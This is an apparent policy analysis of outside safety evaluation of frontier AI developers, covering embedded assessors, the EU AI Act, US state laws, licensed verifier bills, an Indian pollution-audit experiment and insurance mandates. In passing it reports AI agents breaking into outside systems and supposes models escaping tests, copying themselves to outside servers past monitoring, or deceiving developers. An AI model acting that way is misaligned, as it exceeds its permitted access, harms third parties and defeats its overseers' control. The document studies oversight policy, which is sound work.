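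Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and selected test records. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce for its work. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

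OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce may tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in such a model, the board committee would learn about it but the public would not. That is a serious gap, because models in development and internal use are the main reason Apollo gives for putting evaluators inside companies.

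Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what it can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off during part of a training run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

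These terms disappointed people who remembered Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

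Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of the pledge. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair, since OpenAI's researchers are Goodfire's main audience. Goodfire may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less help in judging OpenAI than Apollo's two public reports should.

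OpenAI had said in September that it wanted, among other things, time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, which nobody can exploit.

### What the White House accord adds

The accord of September 29 commits its six signatories to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee that reviews the auditors' findings. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms for companies as "Press ahead,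 project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord's main contribution is to bring in Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which had made no promise like Anthropic's before they signed it. The accord does little to settle how much an auditor should see. Anthropic cites it alongside METR's broad access, while OpenAI presents its own much narrower pilots as a way of keeping the same promise. A company that did less than either could probably also claim to comply.

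### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including attacks designed to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the largest risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

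The developer may do all the testing itself. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The promise of outside evaluation comes from the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies must show that they comply with the Act, either by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

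Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, in addition to the company's own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

- The new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as an existing model whose risks the company has already found acceptable.
- The company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

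A developer releasing the most capable model yet should find it hard to use the safety exception, because the new model can do things that older ones couldn't. The exception for developers that can't find an outside evaluator is easier to abuse, because few organisations can test for these dangers and a developer that offered poor terms might attract none of them. The developer must at least justify the absence of an outside evaluator in its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

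The signatory chooses its outside evaluators, but its report to the regulator must include or link to any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. The public gets at most a summary. At Anthropic, by contrast, the outside evaluator METR publishes its own conclusions, and no regulator has to receive the evidence behind them.

Europe also has a check that developers cannot decline. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can use this power when other information isn't enough to judge whether a developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Act does not guarantee that any given model will get an outside evaluation.

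Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

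### Disclosure in California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models based on their cost and size rather than how risky their use was.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect the following January. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

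SB 53 mentions outside evaluators in two places. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

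New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires an outside audit, because legislators removed that requirement from earlier drafts of both bills. Of the three states with such laws, only Illinois requires one.

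The state penalties are small for large frontier developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By contrast, a developer with $50 billion in worldwide revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion.

### How the arrangements compare

California and New York don't require a checker, so they have no place in most of this comparison:

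| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | The developer under the code, the Commission for its own evaluations |
| What may it see? | Much of what an employee can see | A handful of models and selected records | What the evaluation needs, and source code if the Commission demands it |
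| Who can withhold findings? | Anthropic, if they are confidential | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | The developer can keep them from the public but not from the regulator |
| What follows a failure? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity and a report to a board committee | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| Can the developer end it? | Yes, no law prevents it | Yes, by not renewing it after six weeks | It can leave the code but not the Act |

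The developer picks its own evaluator in every column, and the only real exception is the Commission's power to appoint experts. A developer in Illinois must be audited, but it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

An outside check required by law doesn't necessarily involve deeper access than a voluntary one. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer complied with its duties. METR examined whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right, which is harder and more useful, but Anthropic could end that work at any time. A company that wrote bad safety rules and followed them all might pass the Illinois audit but fail a review like METR's.

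SB 53 can give a voluntary promise some legal force. A large developer must follow its published framework, so if Anthropic promised METR access in its framework and then denied it, California could seek a penalty. Anthropic could avoid this by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which would make it harder to drop the promise quietly.

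Courts may also impose outside checks after something has gone wrong. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress pass a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building ever better successors), and a slower pace at the frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

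Anthropic's strategy has long relied on what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company pushes others to follow. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became much more interested in that practice. He admits that competition also pushes companies away from good practice, and he thinks AI's rapid progress has made the trade-offs more acute.

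Embedded evaluation is a fair test of the race to the top, and the result so far is mixed. Altman matched the promise within a day, but OpenAI's pilots offer much less access than he pledged. Musk and Hassabis praised the idea but committed to nothing similar until the looser White House accord. Example and reputation got more companies to accept outside checks, but not equally demanding ones, which a law could require.

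*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry, or one company in it, shaping regulation to serve its own interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

A mandate would add less to Anthropic's costs than to those of a competitor without embedded evaluators, because Anthropic already works with them. The burden would also be heavier for small companies. An evaluation programme that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10 percent at one with $200 million. Congress could largely solve the problem for small companies with a revenue threshold like California's, which would exempt the smaller company in this example.

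The law would also constrain Anthropic, which could no longer dismiss its evaluators. If government chose or funded them, Anthropic would lose control over their selection too. Sacks's objection is therefore a better argument against letting Anthropic write the law's details than against compulsory testing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the distrust of Amodei but draws a different conclusion. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to go public. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and doubts that the industry should police itself. On that view, the companies' conflict of interest is a reason for the government to police the industry instead.

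### The antitrust risk of acting together

Competitors that discuss voluntary restraint in public risk being sued for it. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, and cite the leaders' public support for one.

American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers, but each may decide on its own to slow down. The subscribers will therefore have to show an agreement, not just similar decisions. When OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on September 25, it had an obvious reason unrelated to Anthropic, since its agents had broken into outside systems. Altman's promise the same day to match Amodei on access for evaluators looks more like a response to a competitor, but that access takes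 nothing away from customers.

Embedded evaluation should therefore be fairly safe from such lawsuits if each company signs its own contract, but evaluators still need to be careful about what they share. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if it passed one company's plans to the other, it could help them coordinate without speaking directly. This risk is a legitimate reason for some redactions, even though they make METR's reports less useful to the public.

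Agreeing on a shared timetable for training new models is much riskier under antitrust law. If Congress set the timetable, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. Without such a law, Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

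## Bills to license private verifiers

A law that requires outside checks must also specify who does them. Under several American bills, the government would choose a goal, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and license private bodies to check whether AI companies achieve it. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They doubt that agencies can write good technical rules for AI. Regulators can describe safe behaviour in advance for an ordinary machine because engineers can largely predict what it will do. This is harder for a machine-learning system because it derives its own rules from data, and people then use it for purposes its designers never tested.

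Hadfield and Clark (2023) point out in *Regulatory Markets* that governments have mostly responded by leaving the technical details to standards bodies. They object that many of these details are political choices, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for faster innovation, and that voters can't remove the engineers who make them.

In a regulatory market, government makes the political decision about what outcome companies must achieve. The outcome can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies must buy supervision from a private regulator that government licenses and audits. A private regulator for banks might build software that regularly samples each bank's transactions and tests its AI. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private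 regulators to produce better tools than an agency would build. Unlike in self-regulation, companies don't choose the outcome they have to meet.

The system works best when officials can count the outcome. Suppose the government allows one fraudulent approval per 10,000 transactions. If the banks under one private regulator average one in 20,000 and the banks under another average one in 2,000, officials can see which regulator is failing without understanding its software. They can't compare the verifiers of frontier developers this way, because a careless verifier's clients may go years without a catastrophe. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

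### Ball's version and the safe harbor

Dean Ball shares their doubts about agencies but would let developers decide whether to take part. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written while he was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, he criticises laws that apply to any model above a fixed threshold. Frontier models soon become ordinary, so the threshold comes to cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also miss important models, and many would not have covered the early "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

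Developers also update their models almost weekly, so Ball would regulate the company instead of each model. He would have government authorise several private bodies that compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He thinks a single government regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons.

Under Ball's proposal, a developer that met a private body's heightened standard of care would get a safe harbor, or legal protection, from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over its customers' misuse of a model. If a criminal used a certified model to write malware that shut down a hospital, the hospital could not win damages from the developer. If the developer's own models escaped from a test and broke into the hospital's systems, the hospital could still sue, because no customer would have misused a model.

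Weil objects that a liability shield gives developers a reason to do only what earns the shield, instead of a broad reason to reduce risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and prevents $50 million a year in expected harm from misuse. A developer that had to pay for all of that harm would install the safeguard. A developer with a shield would install it only if the private body had thought of it and required it.

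The public gives up less if courts rarely hold developers liable for misuse. If a developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard would save it only $5 million a year, so it would omit the safeguard even without a shield. A private body that required the safeguard would then improve matters, but the developer would have little reason to join, because it would be spending $20 million to avoid paying $5 million. An opt-in safe harbor therefore attracts developers most when it spares them a large liability, which is also when it costs victims most.

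### Four versions of the idea

Legislators have written very different versions. The main ones are California's SB 813, Virginia's SB 384, Connecticut's SB 5 and H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

| | California | Virginia | Connecticut | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | Nobody under the early version | Nobody, as it only orders a study | Apparently nobody | The largest frontier developers |
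| Who licenses verifiers? | Private bodies accredited by the attorney general at first, then IVOs named by a new commission | Undecided | The Department of Consumer Protection | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who selects and pays? | The developer | Undecided | Probably the company seeking certification | The developer |
| What does certification earn in court? | A shield from tort claims in the early version | Undecided | Some help, but not full protection | No protection for the developer |
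| Latest status | Failed in 2026 | Report due November 1, 2026 | Law signed, pilot starts July 1, 2027 | In House committees |

SB 813 at first resembled Ball's model. According to Weil, its early version would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. A Senate committee held back the bill in May 2025, and its author rewrote it the following January. The summary of the new version in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* describes a state commission that would designate IVOs, charge them fees and receive yearly reports from them. The summary does not mention a liability shield or a duty for developers to hire an IVO. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7 on January 27, 2026, but Weil reports that the bill failed that session.

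If the new version neither required developers to use verifiers nor rewarded them for doing so, the verifiers California licensed might have had few customers. Speakers at a Fathom workshop in February 2026 said that industry demand for independent checks was not yet strong enough and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists possible incentives for developers, including protection from lawsuits, access to insurance and an advantage over competitors.

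Virginia has not decided whether to license verifiers. The Virginia General Assembly's *SB 384* (2026) directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study verifiers that would check AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The commission must consider the cost, the practices of other states and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. The last question matters most, because without such indicators officials can't tell whether a verifier is preventing harm. If the commission recommends a system, it must also examine whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it.

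Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's AI law in May 2026, and it takes effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 5 in Five*). The law's pilot program for private verifiers begins on July 1, 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and an outside policy institute must evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly bill analysis, 2026). The verifiers will check compliance with the state's AI and data privacy laws, a much narrower job than judging whether a frontier model could cause a disaster.

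Weil says certification in Connecticut will help a company in court without shielding it completely. This preserves more of the developer's incentive to be careful than Ball's safe harbor does, because a victim can still try to show that the company was careless about something the verifier missed. The pilot should show whether companies want certificates on these terms. It will be less useful for judging whether verifiers would be too lenient, because they have good reason to behave well while the state decides whether to keep them.

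### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members of each party. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

That draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo audits by federally licensed IVOs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called that a "non-starter", and that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

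The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
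| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed IVO |

Ball's criticism of fixed thresholds applies only partly here. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them, which protects small companies as computing gets cheaper. But the Act gives no power to lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with 10^25 calculations, the company would fall outside the Act until Congress changed it.

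### Audits, assessments and reports

The Act requires two kinds of outside check. Every large developer must hire an auditor once a year to report whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

A very large developer must also retain an IVO to judge whether its safety measures are good enough, both for releasing its models and for using them internally. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, so the IVO would have a legal right to see roughly as much as METR sees at Anthropic. The IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risk requires it.

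Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring would probably miss a model that was copying itself to outside servers. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix the problem, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and publish a redacted copy of the report. If officials think the developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary can review the redactions.

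If the IVO thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days and, after a formal finding, for renewable 90-day periods. Breaking such an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

The Act is weaker when the danger is serious but not imminent. A developer can owe $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or doesn't respond to its report, but the Act sets no penalty for responding and then leaving the problem unfixed. The Under Secretary's licensing rules could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom welcomed the bill but wants government to have more power to make companies close gaps early. Publicity may help in the meantime, and victims of a later accident could cite the IVO's warning as evidence of negligence.

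The standard is also loose, since IVOs must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model might be expected to bring $100 billion of benefits a year but could cause a $2 trillion catastrophe. A verifier that puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would expect $20 billion of harm a year and pass the model, while one that puts it at 10 percent would expect $200 billion and fail it. No test can settle which estimate is right, so the developer's choice of verifier may decide whether the model passes.

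Even a verifier with the right figure might require too little. At a 1 percent chance, a $100 million safeguard that halved the danger would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, but the model would pass without the safeguard. The Under Secretary could demand more by setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments. As drafted, though, the Act leaves verifiers with much of the political choice that Hadfield and Clark wanted government to make.

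### State laws, lawsuits and OpenAI's support

States could no longer impose duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. This restriction has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own agencies. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive too, because it mostly concerns other risks and seems to impose no duty on frontier developers.

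The Act sets no delay for overriding state laws, but it would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework rules, and the federal ones would not yet apply. Developers would have longer to hire an IVO, because that duty starts a year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027 and the government licensed that IVO in January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

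The Act would give developers no safe harbor. It preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary negligence law, so a developer that passed every assessment could still have to pay its victims. But nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it.

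Without this immunity, a firm with $20 million in assets might refuse to assess a model that could do billions of dollars of damage, and it couldn't pay such a claim anyway. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful, because the firm no longer risks losing its $20 million to a claim. Its main financial risk is then losing its licence.

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment of developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer one federal law over separate state rules.

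The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Weil warns that developers will shop around for lenient verifiers, and this applies to any version of the scheme in which the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Supporters such as Fathom reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. Whether that threat outweighs the incentive to be lenient depends on how much money is at stake and how likely the government is to notice poor work.

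Suppose a verifier has three clients, each worth $5 million a year in profit. If it writes a harsh but accurate report on one of them, that client has a 50 percent chance of leaving, so the expected loss is $2.5 million a year. If it writes a gentle report, it keeps the client but may lose its licence, and with it all $15 million a year. Gentle grading is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above about 17 percent.

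The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified proved unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception is well designed, because it makes an honest warning the best way to keep the licence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete.

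Weil points out that officials may lack the expertise to spot a lenient report before an accident. The Act addresses this by letting the Under Secretary set up expert panels on particular risks and order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Officials could then compare the two reports, which takes less expertise than producing one, but they would still have to decide which to believe if the reports disagreed.

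Supporters also stress the separation of roles. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities, which would avoid the overlapping roles that critics object to at AIUC. But the builder could still choose and pay the tester.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't fully separate them either. The government sets the broad standard and the minimum requirements, but each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Fathom expects IVOs to compete by improving their tests, and it rightly notes that methods written into a statute would soon be out of date. But a developer could look for the licensed IVO whose methods were easiest to satisfy.

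### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence on this dispute. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors.

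The existing system already had several of the safeguards that supporters of IVOs recommend. The regulator certified the auditors, had to recertify each team every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But the regulator only skimmed most reports because it thought they were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably made up at least some of their measurements.

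The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
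- Independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also rechecked some of the factories that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance, which brings the rate down to roughly 6 percent. They also reported pollution levels 50 to 70 percent higher than those reported under the old system.

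Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. A regulator that tried to license only honest firms would therefore have had trouble identifying them.

The factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure or cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations.

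### What the experiment suggests about AI verifiers

The results support Weil's diagnosis. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid were often lenient, even though they needed a licence and could lose it. But Gujarat's regulator rarely checked the reports closely enough to use its power to revoke licences, so the results don't show that revocation is useless. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act could fairly say that an active Under Secretary would do better.

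The experiment also shows a way to keep private verifiers without letting developers choose them. In the example of the verifier with three clients, the verifier would no longer lose $2.5 million by grading honestly, because a client couldn't leave in response to a harsh report. Lenient grading would then not be worth even a small chance of losing its licence. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a fee on very large developers. The Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

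Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most, though they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Rechecks would give auditors only a weak reason to be honest if they still needed to please the factories that hired them, and without rechecks a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Copying only the easiest part, such as a flat fee, might therefore achieve very little.

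The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A college could sample the same chimney ten days later and compare both readings with a legal limit. Two competent IVOs might honestly disagree about whether a model could deceive its developer, and paying for accuracy requires somebody to know the right answer. A 20 percent chance of a recheck would deter the verifier with three clients if every recheck of a lenient report exposed it. If only half of those rechecks did, the chance of losing the licence would fall to 10 percent and lenient grading would be profitable again.

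Parts of an AI assessment are easier to repeat. A second team could rerun the same tests on the same model, confirm that a monitoring system was on, or look for records that the IVO had ignored. Regulators could also watch for fees too low to pay for serious work, which were a warning sign in Gujarat.

Random assignment is harder with few companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and a visit took about a day. Only a handful of developers would qualify as very large, and an IVO might need months to understand one. Replacing the IVO every year would waste much of that knowledge, but a longer assignment would give its staff time to grow close to the developer's. A fixed term of perhaps three years would be a reasonable compromise, provided the developer couldn't end it early.

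Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The factories' response in particular depended on a regulator willing to punish them. The FRONTIER Act as drafted might leave the Commerce Department unable to impose a penalty if it received an accurate report of a serious but not imminent danger.

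## Proposals to make frontier developers buy insurance

In July 2026, Weil proposed requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having their insurers act as the independent verification organizations (IVOs). An insurer would then lose money if its checks were too lenient. In December 2025, Trout had suggested a different mandate that would cover only catastrophes.

### Weil's proposal

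Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum amount of cover, which could vary with what a developer does. It would also check that insurers were solvent and followed normal conduct rules. Insurers would evaluate the developers, and could do so by hiring the specialists who would otherwise work for IVOs or by paying an independent firm. That firm would answer to the insurer, which would lose money if the evaluation was wrong. An insurer could also write safety rules into its policy and refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a problem.

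Each policy would last a year and cover all of a developer's operations. Weil compares it to workers' compensation insurance, where an employer pays a premium based on expected payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year. Some changes would require the insurer to reassess the risk before the year ended.

For example, a developer buys a policy in January. In April it makes its chatbot more concise, which doesn't affect the policy. In June it starts a new frontier training run, so the insurer studies the plans and might charge more or demand tighter security. In September the developer wants to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The insurer would have to assess the risk again, because the developer can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's computers.

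Insurers would base premiums on what they could observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely customers use the models. They would charge extra where the risk was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate.

An insurer can lose no more than its policy limit, so Weil would keep public oversight for larger catastrophes. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. That liability should deter insurers from inventing test results, but it will do less to deter overly optimistic estimates, because it is hard to prove that an estimate of 1 in 10,000 was false.

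### What government would still have to know

Weil says that neither of the government's tasks requires expert judgment about which models are safe. But to set the minimum cover, officials would still have to estimate how much harm a developer could do. To choose between $500 million and $20 billion, they would also need to know how much cover insurers were willing to sell. And they would have to decide which exclusions to allow, because a $10 billion policy that excludes failures of critical infrastructure would pay nothing if a model shut down a power grid.

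A simpler way to set the amount of coverage would be to require developers to buy as much as insurers will sell, much as Congress did for nuclear reactors in 1957. Officials would need to understand the insurance market more than AI, but they wouldn't know whether the coverage was enough.

Regulators would also find it hard to check an insurer's solvency. Solvency rules typically require enough capital to cover a once-in-200-years loss, so an insurer that thinks a $5 billion AI policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a full claim each year may need little extra capital for it. If the true chance is 1 in 100, it may need nearly $5 billion. The regulator can't tell which figure is right without its own estimate of the risk. It could require the full $5 billion in every case, but at the 8 percent cost of capital used earlier, that would add $400 million a year to the developer's bill, however careful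 the developer was.

### Which failures could insurance correct?

Trout first asks whether a company has a reason to take too little care, and whether an insurer could correct that problem. He then asks whether insurers would have the means and motive to improve matters.

Trout works for AIUC, which would probably gain from any law that increased demand for AI insurance. But he doesn't recommend a mandate for the product failures that AIUC's policies cover. Developers already compete to reduce made-up answers because customers want reliable products, and that insurance already has buyers and sellers without a law. He thinks the case for a mandate is strongest for rare disasters that harm third parties.

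He was surprised to find that judgment-proofness was not the main problem even there, since he and Weil had both treated it as the main one. The largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about as much as insurers could cover. Trout also asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks not, and points to other reasons for taking too little care:

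| Problem | Why a developer takes too little care | How an insurer might help |
|---|---|---|
| Race for market share | Work on a rare danger can let a competitor get ahead | Demand the same minimum from every developer |
| Shared research | Competitors can use safety discoveries they didn't pay for | Fund research for all its customers |
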